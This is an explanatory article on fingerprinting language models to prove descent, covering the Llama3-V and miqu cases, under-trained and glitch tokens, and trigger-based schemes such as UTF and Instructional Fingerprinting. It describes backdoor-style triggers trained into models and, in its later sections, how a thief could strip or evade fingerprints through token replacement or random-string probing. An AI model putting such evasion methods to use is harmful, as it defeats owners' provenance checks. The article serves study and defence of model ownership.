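# Fingerprinting language models through under-trained tokens, dialogue patterns and internal representations

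## What a language-model fingerprint is and what it must show

A fingerprint of a language model is a signal in its behaviour or internal activity that helps to show that another model descends from it. A language model consists largely of weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Training takes a great deal of data and computing time, but the finished weights are easy to copy. Anyone with a copy can alter it, rename it and present it as original work. The developer of the original, or source model, may then need to find out whether a suspect model is a derived model, meaning one made by modifying the source.

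In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) count a model as derived if it inherits a substantial part of the source model's learned weights, and with them its behaviour. Two models that share only an architecture, meaning the layout of the computation, are unrelated if each was trained separately. A fingerprint is evidence of where a model came from, but descent alone doesn't prove that anyone broke the rules, because that depends on the licence. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* that open licences often attach conditions such as credit to the authors or non-commercial use.

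### Two cases from 2024

In late May 2024 a team that included two Stanford undergraduates released Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images. Within days a user named pzc163, in a thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, accused the team of copying MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, a model by Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The two models' code and configuration files matched except for variable names. The MiniCPM developers replied in the thread that the Llama3-V weights ran correctly in their own code once they had renamed the parameters, which established that the models shared a design but not that they shared weights.

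The developers' better evidence came from unpublished scans of bamboo strips from China's Warring States period, which they had used to train MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 to read the characters on the strips. They gave 1,000 such images to several models built on Llama 3. Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 gave exactly the same reading for 87% of the images, and no other pair of models agreed on any. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 misread 194, with 182 errors in common. The shared errors matter most because two good models have little reason to make the same mistake independently, whereas both could arrive at the right answer. A copy of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 with noise deliberately added produced nearly the same figures as Llama3-V.

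The two students apologised on 3 June and admitted failing to credit the Chinese researchers, according to Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into ‘propaganda’* (2024). They conceded less than the evidence suggested. South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model* quotes them as saying that "our architecture is very similar". Shao and colleagues cite the episode as a practical use of fingerprinting, which is a little generous, because nobody had prepared a test and the developers were lucky to have taught their model an obscure skill from private data.

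In the other case, an anonymous user posted a strong model under the name miqu-1-70b on or about 28 January 2024. People guessed at its origin from its quality and its prompt format, which matched that of the French company Mistral. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked a "quantised (and watermarked)" version of an old Mistral model. Mensch added that Mistral had retrained that model from Meta's Llama 2. So miqu had at least two ancestors, and tests for descent from Llama 2 and from Mistral's model should both have been positive. The public learned this from Mistral's statement, but if the leaker had disputed it, Mistral would have needed evidence that an outsider could check.

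### The parts of a model and the ways to change them

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can handle. The input embedding is a table with one row of numbers for each token, and the model first replaces every token in the text with its row. These rows then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates them by drawing on the preceding text. The list of numbers a layer produces at a given position is a hidden state, which researchers who compare models also call a representation.

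After the last layer the model has to turn a hidden state back into a word. The output matrix, or unembedding matrix, does this. It too has one row for each token, and the model multiplies each row with the final hidden state to get a score for that token. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, with $W$ for the output matrix, $h$ for the hidden state and $b$ for a list of constants,

$$p(\text{next token}) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b),$$

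where the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and starts again.

Anyone who holds the weights can modify them in several ordinary ways, with or without a wish to hide anything:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on new data and so shifts the weights.
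- LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper form of fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to a large one. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, that means training about 65,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million.
- Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4 where the original used 16.
- Pruning removes single weights or whole units. The hidden states of Llama-2-7b have 4,096 numbers, and those of two pruned descendants, the Sheared-Llama models, have 2,048 and 2,560.
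- Merging combines the weights of several models, usually ones with a common base, into a single model.

The distance between two models' weights is not a reliable test of whether one descends from the other. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) measured this distance between Llama 2 7B and 14 other models of the same architecture. Three unrelated models lay at average distances of 115 to 145, while eleven derived models ranged from 0.7 to 189, so no cut-off separates the two groups. The most distant model, Llemma, was a descendant. Later methods do better by comparing the directions of the weights, or combinations of weights that simple reshuffling leaves unchanged. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that long further training and structural pruning still weaken these methods. All of these comparisons also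 require access to the suspect model's weights.

### Injected and intrinsic fingerprints, black-box and white-box access

An injected fingerprint is added by the model's owner before release by changing the model's weights. Typically, the owner chooses a secret input, the trigger, and fine-tunes the model to give a fixed response to it. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the trigger and checks for that response. *UTF* (Cai, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds its trigger from under-trained tokens, which are vocabulary entries that appeared rarely or never in training. *CTCC* (2025) uses a contradiction between two turns of a dialogue as its trigger.

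An intrinsic fingerprint requires no change to the model, because the tester reads it from features left by ordinary training. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measures how similar two models' representations of the same texts are. Because this method adds nothing to either model, it applies to models that are already public, whereas an owner cannot inject a fingerprint into copies that other people have already downloaded.

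A tester with black-box access can only send queries and read the outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also inspect the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. UTF and *CTCC* need only black-box access, so they suit a suspect model that a company offers through an online interface. REEF needs white-box access, which is easy to get for open models but otherwise depends on the suspect model's developer. Injected fingerprints are often tested with black-box access and intrinsic ones with white-box access, but there are exceptions. One version of *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* injects a fingerprint but needs the suspect model's embedding weights to find it, and some intrinsic methods use only the style of a model's answers.

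Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Shao and colleagues reserve "fingerprint" for the intrinsic kind and call injected fingerprints watermarks, while Xu and colleagues call injected ones invasive fingerprints. In *Hey, That's My Model!*, Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) reserve "watermark" for signals in generated text, which trace a passage to a model rather than one model to another. When Mensch called the leaked Mistral model watermarked, he could have meant either an injected fingerprint or a signal in its generated text.

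The use of triggers to mark ownership comes from work on image classifiers around 2018. *CTCC* and Zhang and colleagues both credit papers from that year by Adi and colleagues and by a different Zhang and colleagues. Those researchers borrowed the idea of a backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker trains into a network so that a special input produces an output the attacker chose. An owner could use a backdoor legitimately by training the classifier to give chosen wrong labels to a few secret pictures, then checking whether a suspect classifier gives the same labels. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* found that short triggers such as "cf", which earlier work had used in text classifiers, did not take hold well in generative models and that fine-tuning easily erased them, so it used longer secret strings followed by an instruction.

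### What a good fingerprint has to do

Effectiveness means the test succeeds on the fingerprinted model before anyone has tampered with it. The usual measure for triggers is the fingerprint success rate (FSR), the share of trigger inputs that produce the target response. Cai and colleagues train only one trigger into each model, so each model's FSR is either 0% or 100%. Intrinsic methods report a similarity score instead.

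Harmlessness means the fingerprint does not make the model worse at its ordinary work, which researchers check by running the same benchmarks before and after injection. Intrinsic fingerprints are automatically harmless. Stealth means someone with a stolen copy cannot easily spot the trigger or the response and block it.

Robustness means that the signal survives changes to the model's weights and to how the model is run, such as added instructions or a filter on its answers. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* uses "persistence" to mean surviving fine-tuning. Russinovich and colleagues call that "robustness", and use "persistence" to mean surviving altered instructions and output filters.

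Reliability, the last of the five criteria, means that the signal appears only where it should. Papers use the word for avoiding two different errors. In a false activation, a fingerprinted model gives the target response to an input that is not a trigger. An ordinary user may then stumble on the fingerprint, and a thief may find it by guessing. In a false match, an unrelated model passes the ownership test, and its developer may be wrongly accused.

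| Work | Its term | What it refers to | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Reliability | Share of random inputs that do not bring out the target response | False activation |
| *CTCC* | False activation | Share of ordinary and near-trigger dialogues that do bring it out | False activation |
| *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* | Reliability | Risk that a publisher claims a model it did not release | False match |
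| Shao and colleagues | Uniqueness | Absence of matches with independently developed models | False match |
| Xu and colleagues | Reliability | No match with unrelated models, and no activation in normal use | Both |

Researchers estimate false activation by sending many inputs to one fingerprinted model, and false matches by running the ownership test on many unrelated models. A low rate of one error is little evidence of a low rate of the other. For example, Chain & Hash, a scheme by Russinovich and colleagues, binds triggers to responses with a cryptographic hash, and "Sure" is one of its 256 possible responses. If "Sure" is the target response, the owner's model might never produce it by mistake on other inputs, but an unrelated model might still answer the trigger with "Sure" by chance.

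### Counting false matches

Many ownership tests produce a score that counts as a match above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more derived models but also wrongly flags more unrelated ones. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-positive rate, the share of unrelated models flagged at the same threshold. TPR at 1% FPR is the true-positive rate, the share of derived models detected, when the threshold is set to give a false-positive rate of 1%.

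The experiment of Tang and colleagues has convenient numbers for a worked example: 98 pairs of related models and 672 pairs of unrelated ones. One per cent of 672 is 6.72, so at most six unrelated pairs may pass. One sorts the 672 scores from high to low and sets the threshold between the sixth and the seventh. If, say, 90 of the 98 related pairs score above that line, the TPR at 1% FPR is 90/98, or about 92%. (The 90 is made up. Tang and colleagues themselves use a fixed threshold of 0.5.)

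A sample of 50 unrelated models is too small to measure a false-match rate of 1%, because a single false match is 2% of the sample. The threshold then has to exclude all 50 models, and the true rate could still be above 1%. The 672 pairs are also not independent trials, because they all come from seven model families.

*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports a related measure, the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate, restricted to false-positive rates up to 5%. This restriction is sensible because the area under the whole curve also counts performance at thresholds no owner could use, such as one that would falsely flag half of all unrelated models.

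### Why the criteria conflict

An owner who injects more triggers has spares if later fine-tuning erases some. But the model has to memorise an odd association for each one, and Xu and colleagues warn that its general ability may suffer more as the number of triggers grows. Intrinsic fingerprints avoid that problem, but making them more robust can produce more false matches. A similarity measure loose enough to match a heavily modified copy may also match models that separate developers trained on similar text.

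When an owner proves ownership by demonstrating a trigger in public, everyone with a stolen copy also learns which input to block. *CTCC* calls this fingerprint leakage, and responds by training the model on a rule that the owner can use to keep making new triggers.

The same paper describes a trade-off between stealth and robustness in earlier injected fingerprints. A trigger written in ordinary sentences gets past an input filter, but later fine-tuning on ordinary sentences may overwrite the model's response to it. Cai and colleagues argue that a trigger made of tokens rarely found in normal text is safer from this interference. But such a trigger looks like gibberish, so a filter can catch it by its perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model.

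## Finding under-trained tokens in a model's vocabulary

An owner who wants to build a trigger from under-trained tokens must first find some. Researchers look for signs in the model's weights that a token rarely appeared in training, then test whether the model can repeat the tokens they suspect. Reading through the vocabulary works poorly because a token's appearance is a bad guide to how often it was used. A row of brackets may be common in program code, while a fragment that looks like ordinary English may hardly occur in the training text.

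### Why such tokens exist

A developer fixes a model's vocabulary before training, by running an algorithm on a sample of text to build a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The usual algorithm, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes or characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in the sample into a new token until the vocabulary reaches the chosen size. The developer often trains the model on different text, so the vocabulary can contain tokens for strings that were frequent in the sample but are missing from the training text.

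The best-known case is " SolidGoldMagikarp" (the leading space is part of the token). Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found it while grouping the token embeddings of GPT models by similarity. When they asked ChatGPT to repeat the string, it answered "distribute". They then tried all 50,257 tokens of the GPT-2 vocabulary on OpenAI's models, and 374 caused trouble. Commenters on the post traced several of these to r/counting, a Reddit forum where people count upwards, one number per comment. SolidGoldMagikarp is the username of a prolific member. The commenters suggested that such names appeared often enough in the tokenizer's sample to become tokens, but that OpenAI later filtered the number-only comments out of the training text. The filtering is a plausible guess, since the data is private.

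Byte-pair encoding leaves unused fragments even when the tokenizer and the model are trained on the same text. Each merge joins two existing tokens, so building a long token leaves its intermediate pieces in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has "oreAndOnline", "InstoreAndOnline" and "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" at the consecutive positions 40,240 to 40,242. If a shorter string occurs almost only inside the longest one, the tokenizer almost always merges it into the longer token, so the shorter token almost never appears in the model's training data. *A new class of glitch tokens* describes a similar leftover, " practition", which occurs only 13 times in OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. Most of those occurrences are misspellings, because "practitioner" and "practitioners" have their own tokens.

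The number of under-trained tokens depends on the tokenizer's design. *MUTANT* (2025) compared two one-billion-parameter models that shared the first 90% of their vocabularies. One tokenizer filled the last 10% with more word pieces and the other with multi-word sequences. The tokenizer with multi-word sequences left far fewer under-trained tokens.

Rarity does not fully predict odd behaviour, however. *Glitch token catalog* counted how many of OpenWebText's 20,610 files contain each token. "EStreamFrame" appears in none of them, which fits the explanation above, but ".[" appears in 20,604 and is still on Rumbelow and Watkins's list of strange tokens. A glitch token is therefore not always under-trained. A fingerprint that has to avoid interference from normal text needs tokens that are rarely used, not just ones that behave oddly.

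### What disuse does to the weights

Let $w_i$ be the row of token $i$ in the output matrix $W$, and $p_i$ the probability that the model gives the token when the final hidden state is $h$. Training lowers the loss $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the token that really comes next in the text. The gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, is for each row

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i} = (p_i - \mathbf{1}[i=y])\,h.$$

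The term $\mathbf{1}[i=y]$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token. Training moves each row against its gradient, so the correct token's row moves towards $h$ and all the others move away from it. A token that never occurs in the training text is never the correct one, so its row moves away from $h$ by $\eta\,p_i h$ at every step, where $\eta$ is the step size.

These pushes come from the same hidden states for every unused token. If those hidden states share a component, the pushes add up in the direction opposite to it, and the unused rows drift together. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, explain the shared direction by noting that a model can make every unused token improbable in any text if it keeps a constant component in its hidden states and gives the unused rows the negative of it. The rows of ordinary tokens are also pulled towards the contexts in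 which they occur, so they point in many directions.

In the input embedding, by contrast, training changes a token's row only when the token occurs in the text, so an unused row keeps its random starting values. If the developer uses weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, the unused row shrinks instead, and a small norm, or length, is a sign that the token was unused. This holds only for models with untied embeddings, meaning separate tables for input and output. In a model with tied embeddings, such as GPT-2, input and output share one table, so updates from the output side also change the rows of unused tokens.

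### The Land and Bartolo procedure

Land and Bartolo turn these traces into a search with four steps.

1. Exclude the tokens that a prompt cannot test. Some are unreachable: decoding the token into text and encoding that text again gives different tokens, so no ordinary input produces it. Others hold only part of the byte sequence of a character and do not form valid text alone.
2. Take tokens that are certainly unused and average their output rows to get a reference vector. Many models have such rows. Rumbelow and Watkins mention that GPT-J, an open model with GPT-2's vocabulary, has 143 dummy tokens that only pad the table to 50,400 rows.
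3. Rank the remaining tokens by the cosine distance between their output rows and the reference. Where the embeddings are untied, the norm of the input row can serve instead.
4. Put each token in the top 2% of the ranking into prompts that call for its repetition. If the model gives the token a probability below 1%, count it as confirmed.

The cosine distance between a row $w$ and the reference $r$ is

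$$d(w,r) = 1 - \frac{w\cdot r}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert}.$$

The cosine distance between a token's row and the reference is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Suppose that rows had only two numbers and the reference were $(1, 0)$. A token with the row $(0.9, 0.1)$ has a cosine of $0.9/0.906 = 0.994$ and so a distance of about 0.006. For $(0.2, 0.9)$, the cosine is $0.2/0.922 = 0.217$ and the distance is about 0.78. The first token goes to the top of the ranking. The length of its row does not affect the distance, so $(0.09, 0.01)$ would rank equally. But a small distance makes the token only a candidate. If the model then repeats it with a probability of 60%, it is an ordinary token whose row happens to point in the same direction as the reference.

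### How many candidates are really under-trained

The share of candidates that passed the last step varied enormously among the models from 2023 and 2024 that Land and Bartolo tested.

| Model | Candidates tested | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 639 | 20 | 3% |
| Gemma 7B | 5,117 | 800 | 16% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2,540 | 556 | 22% |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 2,966 | 2,450 | 83% |

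The 2% cut limits the number of prompts to run and does not estimate how many under-trained tokens a model has. Without the confirmation step, most of the tokens it selects can be ordinary. Ten tokens drawn at random from Llama 2 7B's 639 candidates would include no confirmed under-trained tokens about 73% of the time, while ten from Qwen1.5 32B's candidates would include about eight. UTF chooses its trigger tokens with the same 2% cut, so how unusual they are may depend heavily on the model.

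Testing only the top 2% of ranked tokens can also miss some under-trained ones. Land and Bartolo checked this on OLMo, an open model, by running the repetition test on the whole vocabulary. The full scan confirmed 191 under-trained tokens, of which 175 were among the 993 candidates in the top 2%. The cutoff worked well for OLMo, since it found 92% of the confirmed tokens with about a fiftieth of the prompts. A full scan of Qwen1.5 32B would probably find many more than the cutoff did, because five in six of its candidates were still under-trained.

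The test itself makes an even larger difference. *GlitchProber* (2024) ran a repetition test on all 32,000 tokens of the chat version of Llama 2 7B and classed a token as a glitch if the model did not repeat it exactly. It found 6,425 glitch tokens, a fifth of the vocabulary, whereas Land and Bartolo had confirmed 20 under-trained tokens in the base model. Many of the extra tokens are probably fragments that the model had learned well but seldom had to write alone. Rumbelow and Watkins give the example of "bsite", which ChatGPT repeated as "website", and they put 241 of their 374 troublesome tokens into this "merely confused" group. Land and Bartolo's stricter test is better for fingerprinting, since a fragment like "bsite" may already have a strong association with an ordinary word.

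### Other ways to search

*Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studied 7,895 glitch tokens and found that they tend to lie close together in the embedding table. Their tool GlitchHunter looks for such clusters and tests the tokens in them. Like Land and Bartolo's ranking, it has the weakness that a token stays low on the list if its embedding does not follow the expected pattern.

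Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchMiner*, search by the model's uncertainty instead. They ask the model to repeat a token $t$ and measure the entropy of its prediction,

$$H(t) = -\sum_{v} P(v)\log P(v),$$

which is low when one next token $v$ has nearly all the probability and high when many share it. Computing this for every token would be slow. GlitchMiner therefore starts from one token, takes its 32 nearest neighbours in the embedding table and estimates their entropies from the gradient. It tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the most uncertain of them. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it in three differently worded prompts.

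On ten open models, GlitchMiner's first 1,000 picks included 612 glitch tokens on average, and its first 2,000 included 980. This was a modest improvement of 10% to 11% over earlier methods. Nearly two in five of the first 1,000 picks were ordinary tokens, so this search also needs a confirmation step.

GlitchMiner needs the model's weights because it computes gradients. *AnomaLLMy* (Waligóra, 2024) uses only the model's public interface, which it queries to find single-token predictions made with low confidence. It found 413 major and 65 minor anomalies in GPT-4's vocabulary for $24.39 in fees. An outsider can therefore find some of these tokens in a closed model, at least if the interface gives probabilities.

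*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) takes a more recent approach that doesn't require running the model. It decomposes the output matrix into its main directions and lists the tokens that lie along each. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the strongest directions contained clusters of ethically troubling words, which the paper attributes to text that was too common in training. A striking group of tokens in the weights may therefore be a sign of overuse in training.

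### Whether the natural set identifies a model

If each model had its own set of under-trained tokens, the set would be an intrinsic fingerprint. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) built *LLMmap*, a tool that sends eight questions to an application and identifies which of 42 model versions it uses, with over 95% accuracy. They also proposed identifying models with known glitch tokens, for example by asking a model to repeat SolidGoldMagikarp, but left these probes out of the tool and called their robustness uncertain.

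Under-trained tokens are difficult to use as a fingerprint because the tokenizer largely determines which tokens are under-trained. Rumbelow and Watkins listed strange tokens for GPT-J and two sizes of GPT-2, and the lists were similar but not identical. EleutherAI trained GPT-J separately from OpenAI's GPT-2 but reused its vocabulary, so a test that compared such lists could easily produce a false match. Land and Bartolo informally used Llama 2's under-trained tokens to trace the origin of Mistral's "medium" model. This is a reasonable clue, especially as Mensch had said that Mistral retrained an early model from Llama 2. But an independent developer who adopted Llama 2's tokenizer might get many of the same under-trained tokens.

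Differences between two models' sets of under-trained tokens are also not a reliable sign that the models have separate origins. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token of ten models, and 11,733 tokens failed the repetition test in Llama-3.1-8B against 10,049 in Llama-3.1-70B. The two models have the same vocabulary and developer, yet at least 1,684 tokens fail in one and pass in the other. Larger models may be better at copying awkward strings, which could explain part of that gap.

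How a model responds to such a token may be more informative than whether it fails. The February 2023 post *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* starts from the idea that an unused input embedding keeps its random starting values, so models should make similar mistakes only if they descend from the same random start. For each OpenAI model tested that had been fine-tuned to follow instructions, the experiment identified a token that the model strongly favoured when asked to repeat SolidGoldMagikarp, then measured how much probability five base models gave that token.

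Text-davinci-002 gave the fragment "dis" a probability of 99.99%. Its known base model, code-davinci-002, gave it 32%, and no other base model gave it more than 0.04%. The match for text-davinci-003 was just as clear. For the small text-ada-001, however, the correct base model scored 0.30% and the next one 0.20%, and for two of the seven models no base model stood out. The prompt wording also differed between comparisons, so prompts could have been chosen because they produced a match. A commenter on the post asked for false-positive and false-negative rates on models of known origin. Without those rates, the seven cases are promising, but an owner could not rely on the test. The method also needs token probabilities, which many interfaces do not provide.

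### What repair would do to a fingerprint

Developers have their own reasons to remove glitch tokens, because they can cause wrong answers for ordinary users. On 14 February 2023, within weeks of the discovery, Rumbelow and Watkins noted that ChatGPT appeared to have a patch against them. Later models still have glitch tokens. *Anomalous Tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and r1* lists examples from two of these models, and Tang, Qi and colleagues found that 16,884 of the 248,320 tokens of Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model, failed a repetition test.

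Most repair methods work inside the model. GlitchProber corrects activations while the model runs, GlitchEdit mixes a glitch token's embedding with those of normal neighbours, and GlitchCleaner adds a small LoRA branch that switches on for the affected tokens. Tang, Qi and colleagues instead change the model's input. They first tried deleting the merge rules that create glitch tokens, which repaired 41% of them in Qwen3.8-27B but broke 6.5% of the normal ones. Without "rastructure", for instance, the tokenizer could no longer assemble "Infrastructure". Because there are far more normal tokens, the overall failure rate rose.

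GlitchPatch avoids this damage by acting after the tokenizer has finished. For each glitch token, it finds sequences of normal tokens that spell the same bytes, tests up to eight of them on the model and stores the best in a table. When a user's text contains the glitch token, the program replaces it with the stored sequence. Across the ten models, this repaired 85% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 71% for GlitchCleaner, the best rival method. A token counts as repaired if the model passes tests of repeating its string, spelling it and counting its characters. Performance on normal tokens did not get worse, because the program replaces only glitch tokens.

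Such a repair would remove most of the natural signal from a model's answers. It could also disable an injected fingerprint whose trigger consists of under-trained tokens. The owner would type the same trigger, but the model would receive different tokens from the ones it was trained to respond to. A thief could do this without knowing the trigger or retraining the model. Building the table took between 0.36 and 2.08 hours on eight A100 processors, though the thief would have to rebuild it after any fine-tuning.

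The fingerprint would still be in the weights, so an owner with white-box access could feed the original token IDs directly into the model and get the response, but an owner with only black-box access could not bypass GlitchPatch's table. GlitchEdit might weaken the fingerprint for both kinds of owner, since it changes the trigger tokens' embeddings. Some triggers could escape GlitchPatch because about 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B have no alternative spelling in normal tokens, and others fail its checks. But a trigger of several tokens may stop working if the table replaces even one of them.

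## Training a fingerprint into under-trained tokens

UTF joins some under-trained tokens into a trigger and trains the model to respond with a string of other under-trained tokens. Cai and colleagues presented UTF in October 2024 as an improvement on Instructional Fingerprinting, a method from January of that year, and compared it mainly with that method.

### Instructional Fingerprinting

In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Jiashu Xu and colleagues trained each model to answer ten long triggers with the same word, the Japanese for hedgehog. Each trigger contains a secret string that mixes characters from classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and arbitrary tokens from the model's vocabulary. The simple template adds only the word "FINGERPRINT" after the secret. In the dialogue template, a user asks an assistant to decrypt the secret and hints that it is a fingerprint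 message, and the assistant replies with the Japanese word.

These strings look as odd as UTF's, but they are rare only as whole sequences. The team did not look for rare tokens. Llama's tokenizer often breaks a Chinese character into several smaller tokens, and the team found such tokens in at least some of the data sets it later used for fine-tuning.

For every trigger, the training set also contains five ordinary instructions with ordinary answers, so ten triggers make 60 examples. These regularisation samples keep the model from collapsing into nonsense. The team got better results when it trained the model to predict only the response and not the secret, which is pure noise. Using the dialogue template also helped, with the loss starting at about 1, whereas it often started above 3 with the simple template. If these losses are averages per token, the model initially gave the right token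 a typical probability of about 37% with the dialogue template and 5% or less with the simple one. The team's explanation is that forcing a model to learn text to which it assigns such a low probability damages its other abilities.

The team tried several ways to train the triggers in. Fine-tuning all the weights made the model memorise them, but with the simple template it also lowered benchmark scores. Training only the embedding table did more damage and worked less well, because one table has too little capacity for the task. The third variant adds a small extra component, the F-Adapter, which changes the embeddings before they enter the first layer. If $E$ holds the embedding rows of the input tokens, the first layer receives

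$$E + EAB,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two thin matrices, as in LoRA. The owner trains the embedding table together with $A$ and $B$ and leaves all other weights alone. The owner then publishes the model with the new embedding table but keeps $A$ and $B$ secret.

To test a suspect model, the owner takes its embedding table, applies the secret adapter and runs the original model's layers on the result. The test does not use the suspect model's own layers, so a thief's changes to them cannot affect the outcome. The test requires white-box access, so for owners with only black-box access, the team recommends fine-tuning all the weights with the dialogue template. Cai and colleagues compared their method with this version.

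A model can carry several of these fingerprints. The team injected three into Llama 2 7B one after another with the adapter method, and all three still worked after further fine-tuning. A company that builds on a fingerprinted model could therefore add its own.

### The UTF procedure

UTF has no adapter, no dialogue and no regularisation samples.

1. Rank the vocabulary by how closely each token's output row resembles those of unused tokens, and keep the top 2%.
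2. Draw 11 to 15 of these tokens at random and join them into the trigger. Draw five more and join them into the target response.
3. Fill the training set with copies of this one pair, and fine-tune all the model's weights on it for 30 epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$.
4. Send the trigger to the suspect model. The test is positive if the model returns exactly the target response.

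In the August 2025 workshop version, Cai and colleagues illustrate the idea with a trigger that begins " Mediabestanden Portály oreferrer" and a response that includes " ForCanBeConvertedToF". This cannot be a real pair for a single model if each piece must be one under-trained token, because Land and Bartolo list the first three tokens under Llama 2 and the last under Qwen1.5, which has a different vocabulary. An owner who builds a real trigger should also check that the joined text splits back into the same tokens, since a tokenizer may merge characters where two tokens meet.

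Cai and colleagues rank the tokens slightly differently from Land and Bartolo. They first compute the first principal component $c_1$ of the output matrix, a direction that serves as an estimate of what all the rows have in common, and remove it from every row $u$:

$$u' = u - (c_1^{\top}u)\,c_1.$$

A vector shared by all rows adds the same amount to every token's score, which doesn't change the softmax output, but it makes unrelated rows look alike. (Cai and colleagues print the last factor as the whole matrix $U$, apparently by mistake, and an early version of Land and Bartolo's *Fishing for Magikarp* does the same.) The final version of *Fishing for Magikarp* measures distances between the unaltered rows. Its appendix reports no consistent gain from removing the shared vector. For Gemma 7B, the top 2% contained 797 confirmed tokens with the vector removed and 800 without this step.

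For models with separate input and output tables, such as Llama 2, Land and Bartolo prefer the norm of the input row, whereas Cai and colleagues use the output rows for every model. This choice also makes little difference. On Mistral 7B, the ranking that UTF uses led to 63 confirmed tokens, and the input norm led to 53.

More importantly, Cai and colleagues treat everything in the top 2% as under-trained and report no test of whether the model can repeat the tokens. Land and Bartolo's test confirmed so few of Llama 2 7B's candidates as under-trained that the trigger for the chat version probably consisted mostly of tokens it could handle normally.

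### Why the association might form easily

The argument for using under-trained tokens is that they have few associations for new training to disturb. This is plausible for the trigger, because its tokens' input embeddings can change a lot without affecting text that lacks those tokens. But UTF trains all the weights, including those in the layers that process every input, so the training can also affect other text.

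The argument is weaker for the response. The model has to produce five tokens, and if they are under-trained, it has learned to give them very low probability. Land and Bartolo's 1% limit for a confirmed token corresponds to a loss of $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$, which is higher than the starting loss that Jiashu Xu's team blamed for damage to its models. By the same reasoning, UTF's response should be hard to learn and harmful to train. Perhaps the damage stays small because the model can learn most of the response by changing five output rows that ordinary text hardly uses, but Cai and colleagues did not measure which weights changed.

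They also tested whether other kinds of token work as well as under-trained ones. They trained three altered versions of UTF (ablations) on the same four models of about 7 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B, AmberChat and the instruction-tuned Gemma-7B. One version used tokens from anywhere in the vocabulary, another added readable chat text to the trigger and the response, and a third used secrets in the older style, with Chinese, Japanese and arbitrary tokens. The table gives the share of 500 random strings that produced the secret response, so lower is better. "Failed" means that the model did not give the response even to its own trigger. In all other cases the trigger worked.

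| Method | Llama-2-7B-chat | Vicuna-7B | AmberChat | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTF | 5.6% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% |
| UTF with random tokens | 92.6% | Failed | 40.0% | Failed |
| UTF with added dialogue | 23.8% | Failed | 44.4% | 17.0% |
| UTF with older trigger style | 100% | 0% | 40.4% | 100% |
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 65.6% | 83.4% | 24.8% | 0% |
| Training time, UTF and its variants | 6 min | 6 min | 15 min | 26 min |
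| Training time, Instructional Fingerprinting | 25 min | 30 min | 40 min | 50 min |

Random tokens failed on Vicuna and Gemma. Cai and colleagues suggest that these models already had firm associations for some of the tokens and so did not learn the new one. Other results in the table do not fit their argument. The older trigger style uses tokens that were not chosen for being under-trained, yet it worked on all four models. The version with added dialogue contains under-trained tokens but failed on Vicuna. Random tokens also worked on Llama-2-7B-chat, even though it shares a base model and a vocabulary with Vicuna and should therefore have firm associations for the same tokens.

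Each cell comes from one trained model with one randomly drawn pair, so three failures in twenty could depend on the draw as much as on the type of token. Ten draws per cell would have settled this and would have taken about an hour of training per method on Llama-2-7B-chat. The experiment shows that a string of top-ranked tokens can serve as a trigger, but it is only weak evidence that such strings work because their tokens are under-trained.

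### What the random strings measure

UTF scored 94.4% for reliability on Llama-2-7B-chat, which means that 28 of the 500 random strings triggered a response that only one secret input should produce. At that rate, someone sending such strings would need about 18 on average to see the response, and would have a 94% chance of seeing it within 50. Ordinary users are unlikely to discover it by accident because they don't type strings of random tokens. But a thief who suspects a fingerprint can easily send them, and would notice the same strange five-token answer coming back.

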